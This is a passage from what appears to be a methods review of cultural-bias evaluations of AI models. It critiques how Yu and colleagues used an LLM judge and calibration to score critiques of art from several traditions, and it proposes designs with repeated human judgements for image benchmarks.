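To test the second explanation, Yu and colleagues removed the culture label from the judge's prompt and had it score 50 of GPT-4o's critiques again. The gap grew from 0.54 to 0.61 points, and they conclude that judge bias does not explain the gap. But the judge could still infer the culture from a critique that discusses, for example, a Ming dynasty painter, or from the expert's text that it uses for comparison. The test shows that the label itself did not cause the gap, but the judge could still be biased.

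Human scores could provide a better test. Experts scored 450 critiques, including 99 of Chinese art and 97 of Western art. If the judge's gap on these critiques were larger than the experts', the difference would be evidence of bias. Yu and colleagues instead used the human scores to adjust the judge's average score *S*:

$$S^* = 1 + 4\,\sigma(aS + b)$$

They chose *a* and *b* to match the human scores as closely as possible. On critiques held back for testing, this reduced the average error only from 0.454 to 0.446. Like a pooled reward model, the formula also can't correct a bias against one culture, because it uses the same *a* and *b* for all six traditions. If the judge scores every critique of Chinese art too low, the formula adjusts those scores in the same way as equally low scores for Western art.

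The result also depends heavily on which judge is used. Yu and colleagues first considered averaging two judges, but Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 had an intraclass correlation of −0.50, where 1 means identical scores. Yu and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the judges using the scale differently. A difference in strictness can bring the correlation closer to zero but can't make it negative, so the two judges must also have tended to rank critiques in opposite orders.

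Yu and colleagues chose Claude Opus 4.5 as the judge partly because its scores showed the cultural gap in a consistent direction. Using those scores as evidence of the gap is therefore partly circular, and they acknowledge that they could not confirm the result with several judges.

Even the experts agreed only moderately with each other, and less on cultural interpretation than on coverage and writing quality. The researchers could find expert annotators only for Chinese and English, so the scores may not reflect how specialists writing in Korean, Arabic or Hindi would judge critiques of their own traditions.

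### Repeated judgements from each group

Wu and Bodhwani argue that tests of multimodal systems should distinguish the people shown in an image from the people who judge it. They recommend matched scenarios and repeated judgements, which could show whether a model responds to a real difference between groups or only to superficial features of an image. They present this as a priority for future work. Their survey focuses on language models, and they do not count how many image benchmarks already meet this standard.

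Such a test would have several raters per group choose between two images of the same practice, and would collect repeated answers from the same people. None of the main cross-group image datasets described so far has all three of these features. Hall and colleagues had only one rater per region for each item. Rastogi and colleagues collected ratings of single images, as did *Jury Duty*.

A test of this kind need not be larger than existing datasets. If ten people from each of two groups each judged 500 pairs and then judged 50 of them again, they would make 11,000 choices, about as many as the ratings in *CulturalFrames*. The labels from five people in each group could be used to identify the contested pairs, and those from the other five to score the model. The repeated judgements would show how often people changed their minds.
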